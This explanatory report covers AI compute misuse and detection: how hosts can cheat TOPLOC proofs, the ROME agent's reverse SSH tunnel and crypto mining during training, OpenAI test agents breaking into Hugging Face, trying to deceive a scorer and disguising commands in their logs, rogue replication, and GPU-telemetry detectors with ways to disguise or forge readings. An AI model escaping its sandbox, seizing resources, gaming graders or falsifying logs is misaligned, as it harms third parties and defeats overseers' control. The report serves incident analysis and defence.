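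Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on two types of GPU and several versions of the software. At most 28 exponents differed when the host had run the right model, compared with at least 125 when the host had run a different one. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests, but the researchers chose its limits after studying some of the same results, so a test on new models and hardware would be stronger evidence.

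Verification is much faster than generating the answer. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes how a team trained a language model with the help of untrusted hosts, puts the difference at up to 100 times. The team could save more by checking only a random sample of each host's work, rewarding valid results and penalising invalid ones. For example, if a verifier checks 10 per cent of batches at random, the chance of catching a host who cheats on 20 of them is:

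- 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent

False identities don't help a host pass this check, because the verifier compares the proof with its own calculation, not with another host's answer. A host that has been caught might still use a false identity to return.

A host can cheat TOPLOC by writing the answer with a small model and then running the promised model over it once to produce the proof. The proof shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Ong and colleagues also expect slight changes to a model's weights or prompt to be much harder to detect than the changes they tested. A host who saves memory by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 is also hard to detect, because the results differ only slightly.

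Even a perfect version of TOPLOC would not show that anyone had permitted the work. If a thief rents a GPU with a stolen card and asks the host to run a public model that writes phishing emails, an honest host will run that model and the proof will be valid. The proof would also be valid if an AI agent had rented the GPU without its operator's knowledge. It covers the model and the text it processed, but does not record who placed the order or whether they paid with their own money. When a tenant on Akash pays with his own cryptocurrency keys, the marketplace may have only a certificate and a payment address with which to check either.

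## The ROME agent on Alibaba Cloud

In December 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that during training an AI agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The agent was running on the team's own cloud machines, so checking the customer's identity could not have exposed the problem. The first-hand account, a short passage in Wang, Xu and colleagues' technical paper *Let It Flow* (2025), gives fairly good evidence that the agent's actions caused the suspicious network traffic, but little evidence of why the agent took them.

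### How the team trained the agent

The team was developing ROME, a language model with 30 billion weights that writes software and runs commands on a computer. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and its weights are adjusted to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. Each task came with unit tests, short programs that check whether the code works. The paper's method rewarded the agent only if its work passed every test.

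Each attempt, or episode, takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's programs away from other systems. The model uses tool calls to ask for actions, such as running a command, and the sandbox carries them out and returns the output. The team's software could intercept the sandbox's requests to the model. Each request contained the history of the episode so far, which provides a detailed record of what the agent tried to do.

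### How the team traced the traffic

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, a traffic filter that the provider runs for its customers, covered the training servers. Firewalls are best known for blocking unwanted connections from outside. This one also checked outbound traffic, meaning connections that begin inside the network, and its alerts started the investigation:

1. Early one morning the firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.
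2. The team assumed that someone had set the outbound rules wrongly or that an outsider had broken in.
3. The violations returned at irregular times and in several training runs.
4. The team compared the times of the alerts with its system readings and its records of the agent's training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.
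5. In the model's logs, the team saw that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic.

An outside attacker was a sensible first guess. Trend Micro has described several criminal groups, including Kinsing and TeamTNT, that mine cryptocurrency on hacked Alibaba Cloud servers and disable the provider's security features. An ordinary break-in can also produce similar alerts. *SecRespond* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate attacks, includes a scenario in which an intruder opens a remote-control connection from a hacked server and installs a miner. The investigator receives alerts about the connection but not the miner.

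The firewall's record and the agent's record answer different questions:

| Question | Firewall record | Agent record |
|---|---|---|
| When did the traffic leave, and from which server? | Yes | Only the time of each command |
| Where did it go? | Yes | Only if a command or its output names the address |
| Which command came before it? | No | Yes |
| Did the task ask for it? | No | Yes |
| Which program on the server sent it? | Usually not | Not reliably |

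The firewall record alone would not have let the team distinguish its agent from an intruder on the same server. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a similar problem for outside services that an agent attacks. These services can see the agent's traffic and the accounts it uses, but not which model, session or customer is behind it.

The agent's record was also hard to use alone, because the team trained ROME on more than a million records of agents at work, and without the alerts nobody would have known which episodes to read. The first warning had not come from the training curves, which show how well a model is learning. According to *AUDITA* (2026), standard agent logs also do not tie each entry to a verified identity, and nothing proves that they are complete.

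How much a match in time proves depends on how often the agent was active. Suppose that episodes with tool calls filled 90 per cent of the day on one server, and that an intruder unconnected with the agent caused ten alerts at random times. The chance that all ten would fall within an episode is:

- 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35 per cent

If episodes filled only 10 per cent of the day, the chance would be one in ten billion. Wang and colleagues do not report the number of alerts or the share of time the agent was active, so their stronger evidence is the logs of the agent's actions, which they describe but do not publish.

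### What the paper reports and leaves out

In the action the team found most striking, the agent used SSH, the remote-login program, to open a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. In a reverse tunnel, the server makes the connection itself instead of waiting for a user to log in, and the computer at the other end can then send traffic back through it. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not prevent this. The agent used the tunnel, but the paper does not state the purpose.

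The team also reports that GPU capacity meant for training was used for cryptocurrency mining, which raised the team's costs. A quota check would probably have missed this because the team already had the GPUs, but the mining showed up in the network traffic, as it often does on stolen cloud machines.

The passage does not give the date of the incident, the number of affected episodes, how long the mining lasted or how much cryptocurrency it produced. It includes no task prompts, commands or full logs. It also leaves out whether the firewall blocked any of the traffic and how programs in a sandbox could reach the GPUs and the internal network.

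Two other missing details might help explain the agent's behaviour: who controlled the computer that accepted the reverse tunnel's connection, and who controlled the account or wallet that a miner normally needs to receive coins. If these belonged to a known criminal group, a break-in or a malicious file would be more likely. If the agent had created the wallet itself, there would be a stronger case that it was trying to obtain money.

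It is also unclear which model was responsible. Press reports name ROME, but the passage refers only to "the agent" and appears in a part of the paper about collecting training data. The team collected some of that data by running other models, including Anthropic's Claude. However, the passage also mentions records from reinforcement learning, so the agent was probably ROME or an earlier version of it.

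### Possible explanations

Wang and colleagues call the tunnel and the mining "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" may refer to a long-standing concern in AI safety that systems with very different goals could all seek money or computing power, because these are useful for almost anything. Or it may mean only that the actions were by-products of the agent's work. The paper does not define the word or quote any of the agent's reasoning that gives acquiring resources as a goal.

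The reward described in the paper gives little direct reason to mine. Coins do not help code to pass a unit test, and the team says that neither the tunnel nor the mining was necessary for the tasks. Training can still reinforce a useless action by chance. The paper's method gives each action a share of the final reward:

- credit = γ^d × final reward

Here d is the number of steps between the action and the end of the episode, and γ is at most 1. If γ were 0.95, an action ten steps before the end of a successful episode would receive 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, of the reward, even if it had contributed nothing. Over many episodes this effect should largely cancel out, because successful episodes without mining receive credit too. Training would consistently favour mining only if mining were correlated with success.

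If the agent had learned to seek resources this way, it should have sought them more often as training continued. The irregular alerts do not show such a trend, though they are a poor measure of how often the agent tried. A graph of unsafe actions per thousand episodes at each stage of training would be much better evidence, but the paper does not include one.

The behaviour could also have arisen by chance during exploration. The training data of a model trained on a large amount of public code probably includes instructions for tunnels and miners, and reinforcement learning makes the model try many different actions. If the agent did something like this once in 100,000 episodes, a million episodes would produce about ten cases. This explanation fits the irregular timing and requires no goal beyond the task. It is less convincing for mining than for a stray network probe, because setting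 up a working miner usually takes several correct steps.

A third possibility is that something in the agent's working materials caused the behaviour. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, any of which could have contained a malicious instruction or a software package with a hidden miner. The agent would have started the action by following the instruction or installing the package, so the timing and tool calls would look much the same. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports an official Chinese warning that malicious add-ons for AI agents can trick users into running miners. Nothing connects those add-ons to this incident, but they show that this route is realistic.

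The paper says that the task prompts did not ask for tunnelling or mining. It does not say whether the team searched every file and package the agent used. The activity therefore more likely came from the agent than from an unrelated break-in, but the evidence does not show whether the agent was seeking resources, exploring at random or following someone else's instructions.

### Errors in later accounts

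The passage attracted wide attention in March 2026, after Alexander Long, the head of an AI research company, posted it on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that neither Alibaba nor the paper's lead author immediately answered its questions. Several accounts added claims that the paper does not support:

- The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. The paper reports no such decision.
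- The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests an escape. The agent's actions crossed the limits of its sandbox, but the paper does not say that the model copied itself elsewhere or that the team lost control of it.
- Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) says that alarms went off and ROME "was stopped". According to the paper, the violations recurred over several runs, and it does not describe how any of them ended.
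- heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* says that the researchers ruled out prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads. They ruled out only requests in the task prompts.
- grith's *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, from a company preparing to sell security software for agents, adds that the agent entered cloud billing accounts. The paper's account of the incident mentions none.

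The OECD's entry in a public incident database, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), summarises the case correctly. However, its AI-generated reasons for classifying the case as harmful come from other stories, including a lawsuit over a chatbot user's death. A researcher who counted incidents by their recorded harm could therefore misclassify this one.

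### The team's remedies

Wang and colleagues responded mainly by changing the training data. They analysed the logs and sorted the problems into three groups: unsafe actions, failure to stay within set limits, and behaviour that people cannot reliably interpret or audit. They then collected, bought and generated examples of each.

The team also built a red-teaming system to create situations where the agent might go wrong. It hid dangers in the prompt, code repository or tool descriptions of otherwise ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for example, it might steer the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The researchers also produced examples of the same tasks done safely, for later training.

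The paper does not show how well this worked. Its published tests cover programming, tool use and other general tasks, but none measures how often the agent took unauthorised actions before and after the new training.

Axios also mentions that the team tightened restrictions, and ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) says that it hardened its sandboxes. The paper's account of the team's response does not include either change.

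Safer training would make harmful actions less frequent, and limits on outgoing connections would reduce the damage from the rest. A team could block all outgoing connections by default and allow only the addresses a task needs, such as an internal copy of common software packages. This would stop a tunnel to an unlisted address even if the agent had learned to open one. But it would break tasks that need the open internet, and an agent could still misuse a permitted site to send data out.

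### How to match network and agent records

Other teams can use the method from this case if they prepare their records in advance:

1. Synchronise the clocks of the firewall, the servers and the agent software. An error of one minute could link an alert to the wrong command.
2. Give each episode its own number and, if possible, its own network address. Record the time and content of every tool call.
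3. Log every outbound connection, including those the firewall allows, with its time, source, destination and volume.
4. Record which program on the server made each connection and which program had started it.
5. For each alert, find the tool calls shortly before it and any programs still running from earlier calls.
6. Compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance, then read the commands and the files the agent used.
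7. Repeat a suspicious episode in a sealed copy of the environment, and check whether the alerts stop when the agent is paused.

Timing helps link network traffic to an agent's actions because the traffic follows them. *ANT* (2026), a dataset that places agents' tool use and network traffic on one timeline, shows bursts of traffic near the start of each type of action. But a miner can keep running long after the command that started it, so searching only the few seconds before each connection would fail to link some of its later connections to that command.

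On a busy server, timing alone may leave several suspects. If 20 episodes run at once and each makes a tool call every 30 seconds, the number of calls in the five seconds before an alert is, on average:

- 20 × 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 calls

Separate network addresses would identify the episode immediately. Otherwise, the records in step 4 can link the two logs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes Sysmon, a system-monitoring tool that logs new programs and network connections and can log which program looked up an internet address. The paper suggests such logs as an option but does not test them.

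The agent should not be able to change any of these records. If it can edit its own log or switch off the monitoring program, a missing entry doesn't show that the agent did nothing. A firewall outside the server is harder for the agent to tamper with, which is one reason to keep the firewall's log even when the agent's own log seems complete.

In this case, researchers linked to Alibaba were using Alibaba's cloud. On most clouds, the provider has the firewall log and the customer has the agent log, so neither can match alerts to the agent's tool calls alone. The provider can send the customer the time, server and destination of each alert without reading any prompts, and the customer can search for the corresponding tool calls. A customer who had mined cryptocurrency deliberately could falsely blame an agent, so the provider would need to see the matching records before accepting that explanation.

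## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran commands on 41 of its machines. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time and had meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out without knowing whose they were. The agents were looking for information about their test. They were not trying to replicate themselves, and OpenAI's account does not describe any of them copying a model to another machine.

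### The intrusion as Hugging Face saw it

Hugging Face automatically processes datasets its users upload. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a dataset that made one of the processing machines run code. The intruder then took control of a whole server, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

The first probes did not raise an alarm. Rob Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the breach, writes in a summary for the training organisation SANS that each probe fell below the level at which staff would have investigated. Hugging Face noticed the break-in when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security readings, connected several signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests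 that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Lee says it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, because the agents had scattered test code that responders could not distinguish from real rootkits, malware that hides deep in a system.

The investigators first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

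Accounts of the damage differ. Lee wrote that, according to Hugging Face, the intruders took no user data. But Hugging Face later reported, in a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test. In its August technical report, OpenAI added that they downloaded four private code repositories.

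### From the first internet access to attribution

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires agents to find and exploit software flaws. They could install software only through an internal package store, a server that holds copies of common programs. They reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the store. They then took over a customer's program at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

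| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a message board inside the package store |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine reveals internal settings |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First command runs on a Hugging Face machine |
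| 12 July | Agents gain control in several clusters |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action; Hugging Face cuts off access that day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads it to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI and Hugging Face date the start of the campaign differently because they count from different events. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when the agents reached the internet, and dates the compromise of Hugging Face from 11 July. Hugging Face counts from 9 July because the agents' logs, which it recovered from the hijacked program at Modal, include their preparations. By Hugging Face's count, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent less than two and a half of those days inside its systems.

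The records from Modal don't match exactly either. Hugging Face's records begin about six hours before OpenAI says the agents first ran code on Modal. The earlier entries may be requests the agents sent before they could run commands.

### Why Hugging Face could not name the attacker

Hugging Face recognised that it was dealing with an AI agent. Its disclosure of 16 July describes an autonomous system that performed many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. But the company did not know which model the system used or who was running it. It thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model.

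The evidence on Hugging Face's machines could not establish whether a criminal was behind the attack. The agents used real users' credentials, attacked from a program that belonged to someone else, and passed commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The speed and number of actions suggested automation, but a criminal could have chosen the target, started the same kind of agents and left them to run unattended.

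The two companies identified the agents' owner by comparing records. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data. Three days later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

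Hugging Face inferred from the agents' recorded actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had at the time, suggests a different motive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

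Each task required the agent to capture a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. OpenAI had not switched on any check of how the flags were obtained, but the agents believed the scorer would run one, so they looked for a way to deceive it.

The transcripts are better evidence of motive than Hugging Face's logs, but Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

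Some of the transcripts were unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 in which an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. They saw only small tests of this trick, and setting it up left visible traces. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs Wijk and colleagues found.

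### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI's report gives the main ones:

- On 12 May an agent left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Others began to answer and leave notes of their own.
- By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access at around that time.
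- On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a security tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the store fail. Staff found an unauthorised administrator account, rebuilt the store and blocked the flaws they knew about.
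- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day through a different flaw.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. Staff had treated the compromised store as a fault to repair, although the agents that had broken into it were about to run again. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the scan of 27 June could have led OpenAI to stop the test two weeks before the breach.

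OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for. A platform that receives only the agents' requests can't use such a monitor.

The test made trouble more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents given more time to work were more likely to join the board. A provider could therefore monitor an agent more closely when it keeps retrying a task it cannot complete.

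### What 700 agents mean for account limits

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of roughly 60 each. They assigned one another work, and some ruined their own chances on the test to try something that might help the rest.

Many services limit what a single account or machine may do. Suppose a platform investigates any account that makes 100 failed requests in an hour. If 700 agents with separate accounts each make 20 in that hour, the platform receives 14,000 failed requests but investigates none of the accounts.

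The agents in this case had far fewer accounts than that. They shared the 14 credentials found on 10 July, and OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on other services, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly 108 hours. If they had been spread evenly, the rates would have been:

- from one machine: 17,600 ÷ 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour
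- from each of 14 accounts: 163 ÷ 14 ≈ 12 actions an hour
- from each of 700 agents: 163 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.23 actions an hour, or about one every four hours

The actual activity came in bursts, and many actions did not use these accounts, so the figures only illustrate the problem. A limit on each agent would have been almost useless, and a limit on each account that seemed generous for an ordinary programmer might still have allowed the attack. The volume was easiest to notice at the hijacked program at Modal, which Hugging Face did not control.

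Platforms therefore also need limits on groups of accounts. They could look for several accounts that suddenly request the same private dataset, contact the same outside address or upload files with the same unusual feature. Hugging Face's monitoring similarly connected separate signals. But a class of students doing the same exercise may also look like a coordinated group.

The company that runs the agents is in a better position to count them. It can set one budget for all of a customer's agents and keep a way to stop them together. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a given test at once. Stopping agents one at a time would have worked badly here because new agents could still get the techniques and passwords that stopped agents had posted on the message board.

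The same problem recurred after the breach, on 19 July, when agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator rights. They also broke into other parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, which finally triggered the alert.

### Rogue replication

METR's 2024 paper *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* describes a more serious hypothetical scenario, rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control obtain computing power, run more copies of themselves and resist attempts to shut them down. The agents might start from stolen or published weights, pay for GPUs with money from fraud, and spread across many hidden sites.

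The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured some of the necessary skills. It reported in 2025 that the best models' success rate on tasks related to replication had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in about two years. It cautioned that the tests were simplified and that a replication attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

One reason for the caution is that replication requires several steps in a row. If it took five independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, the chance of completing them all would be:

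- 0.6^5 ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent

But an agent can try again. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be:

- 1 − 0.92^20 ≈ 0.81, or 81 per cent

Real attempts are not independent, because they would all fail if one required step were beyond every model. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders. However, the Hugging Face breach shows that agents can share what they learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

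The breach included some of the steps that rogue replication would need, but not the central ones:

| Step | What happened in the breach |
|---|---|
| Reach the internet | Agents did this through the package store |
| Obtain accounts | Agents used credentials that other people had exposed |
| Control other people's computers | Agents did this at Hugging Face and in a customer's program at Modal |
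| Copy a model's weights | OpenAI's report describes no case |
| Run a copy outside OpenAI | OpenAI's report describes no case |
| Pay for computing power | OpenAI's report describes no case |
| Survive a shutdown | Later agents reused old keys, but OpenAI could still stop the models |

The agents controlled Hugging Face's machines with small programs, while the models ran at OpenAI. When many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop to both the ended runs and a lack of useful results, but they don't know why so many runs ended at once. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and inference of the main model involved, though a model with working copies elsewhere could have continued.

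Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. The agents also escaped, but unlike the worm, they did not copy themselves to each new machine. One of the METR investigators called the breach "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. That seems a fair judgement of the agents' ability to break into computers and work together, but the breach is weaker evidence that they could keep themselves running.

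OpenAI found in later tests that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is reassuring about models that people use through OpenAI, but anyone running a stolen copy could leave those protections out.

### The warning about smaller GPU rental firms

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in 2026 about smaller GPU rental firms. The concern is worth taking seriously because some marketplaces rent machines without asking for identity documents, and the host may be one person with no security staff at night. One copy of a very large model may fit on a single rented server. Human intruders already run AI models on stolen cloud machines.

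The breach supports part of this concern. The agents gained full control of a container at Modal, an outside cloud company, and used it as their base for days. But they got in because a customer had left a program open to anyone on the internet. Modal says its own platform and the barriers between its customers were not breached. A customer of a much larger cloud could make the same mistake. The agents did not rent the machine, so an identity check on new tenants would not have stopped them.

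The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI failed to stop them despite weeks of warnings. A firm's size is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Better signs are that it checks who is paying, notices unusual activity from existing customers, and has someone who can disconnect a machine at the weekend.

A model that tried to copy itself would also have to move a lot of data. The largest download whose size OpenAI gives was 731 MB. A trillion-weight model, at about 1,000 GB, is more than 1,300 times larger. The company that holds the weights has a good chance of noticing such a transfer if it limits outgoing traffic. The firm renting out the destination machines would find the transfer harder to spot, because its legitimate customers download models too.

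## Telling AI training from other work by GPU telemetry and power

A provider that fails to notice a stolen model arriving on its machines can still monitor what its GPUs do afterwards. Three experiments published in 2026 tried to detect AI training, one from the GPU's own readings, one from a sensor on its power cables, and one from the simulated electricity use of a whole data centre. All three methods detected nearly all ordinary training and much of the training that someone had tried to hide. This only partly helps a public provider, because most training on its machines is permitted and a rogue model may only run inference.

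### Why training leaves a physical trace

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that takes about twice as much arithmetic, and a weight update.

Training needs a backward pass as well as the forward pass that inference uses. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the finished model on it, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that it also takes about three times as much energy. Someone who wants to hide a training run can spread this energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it, because the model stops learning without the backward pass.

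The GPU's power draw dips briefly during the weight update, probably because it spends most of its time moving data to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update distinguishes training from other work more than anything else does.

The GPUs in a large training job also calculate in unison and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle based on published measurements. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second. The GPUs calculate for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and their power draw falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. An inference service usually has no such cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the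 mix of requests changes constantly. The cycle is also very weak on a single GPU, which has no results to exchange. On one NVIDIA A100 drawing about 370 watts, the power varied by only a few watts.

A single reading is seldom enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran an H100 in 286 configurations that did not involve training, most of them AI inference. In 101 of these, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

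### The telemetry experiment

Rahman and Tajdari published their experiment in June 2026. They used only nine routine signals from the GPU's driver, and reading these doesn't measurably slow the job. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. The jobs comprised 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines.
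2. They recorded the nine signals once a second.
3. They divided the recordings into windows of 30 seconds and calculated 166 statistics for each window. These included the average power draw, how much it varied, and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals.
4. They used labelled windows to train a random forest. This is a classifier made of many decision trees, in this case 400, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the statistics. The forest combines their answers.
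5. They tested it on runs it had not seen. All windows from one run stayed together, so the classifier could not score well merely by recognising a run from its training data.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of the windows as training or not training. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds.

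When trained on eight of the nine GPU models, the classifier was also more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth. Classifiers trained on a single GPU model did much worse, and those trained on only one consumer GPU were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs. A provider with mixed hardware would therefore need training examples from several GPU models.

The researchers then tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they developed 20 kinds of disguise for training runs, adding examples of each to the classifier's training data before the next round. When trained only on ordinary jobs, the classifier missed every run that used one particular disguise. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected every run that used it.

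A real evader might use a new kind of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would detect one, Rahman and Tajdari left out each kind of disguise in turn, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the kind left out. It detected an average of 95.2 per cent of disguised training across the 18 kinds that did not rely on inside knowledge of the classifier. In the worst case, in which the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it detected only 43 per cent.

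The average is probably too reassuring, because it counts every disguise equally and an evader would choose the best one he could find. Even among the 18 outside disguises, the most effective reduced the detection rate to 59 per cent. When the disguised training used several GPUs, the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it.

All the tests ran on single machines with up to eight GPUs. They also left out some common cloud work, such as inference services with many simultaneous users and large data-processing jobs, so the false-alarm rate could be higher or lower on a commercial cloud.

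### False alarms among 10,000 jobs

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if the thing being sought is rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs on machines where training is forbidden, and ten of them are hidden training runs. Applying Rahman and Tajdari's rates to whole jobs gives:

- hidden runs flagged: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10
- other jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306
- share of flags that are right: 10 ÷ 316 ≈ 3 per cent

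If staff needed 20 minutes to check each flag, they would spend about 105 hours finding ten hidden runs. They would also have to question 306 customers who had done nothing wrong.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and the same recall, the result would be far better:

- other jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10
- share of flags that are right: 10 ÷ 20 = 50 per cent

The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, and the provider could lower the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold at which it acts. With a higher threshold, the classifier would normally miss more hidden training, so the second calculation's assumption that recall stays at 98.9 per cent is optimistic.

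Accuracy is a poor measure when hidden training is so rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 9,990 of the 10,000 jobs correctly, or 99.9 per cent, but would miss all ten that were hidden training. In the experiment, 97.4 per cent of the classifier's flags were correct, but more than 60 per cent of the runs were training.

The published rates also apply to windows, whereas the example applies them to jobs. An hour contains 120 separate windows of 30 seconds. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance that a permitted one-hour job would receive at least one false flag would be:

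- 1 − 0.9694^120 ≈ 0.98, or 98 per cent

A provider that investigated every flagged window would soon be investigating almost every user. Waiting until half of a job's windows were flagged would nearly eliminate false alarms if errors were independent from window to window, but they probably aren't, because a simulation that resembles training in one minute is likely to resemble it in the next. The false-alarm rate for whole jobs therefore has to be measured separately, on whole jobs.

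### Why readings from the host can be forged

The nine signals reach the provider through software on the host, and anyone who controls that software can change them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* warns that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters, and that even high-end GPUs such as the H100 have no built-in log protected against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a dishonest operator could also record the readings of a permitted job and replay them while another job is running.

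Falsified readings are less of a risk when tenants work in containers, because the provider controls the driver, though an intruder who gains administrator rights could still falsify them. On a bare-metal server, or a virtual machine with direct access to the GPU, the tenant controls the driver, so the provider would have to rely on the suspected tenant for the readings. On a marketplace, neither the tenant nor the marketplace can rely on readings from the host.

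Rahman and Tajdari recommend three protections in case the operator is dishonest. The monitoring program would read the counters through a route the operator cannot alter. The hardware would sign each set of readings along with a fresh random number, so that nobody could replay an old set. The hardware would also verify the monitoring program before starting it. Signed hardware reports already exist for other purposes, but Rahman and Tajdari say this combination has yet to be built.

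A separate electricity meter provides a simpler check. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug, a cheap meter that fits between the computer and the wall socket, and compared its readings with the GPU's. For ordinary jobs, each extra watt reported by the GPU corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts during some disguised ones, and the GPU's counters did not record this extra power. A provider could investigate when the gap between the two readings is unusually large, even without knowing what the job was.

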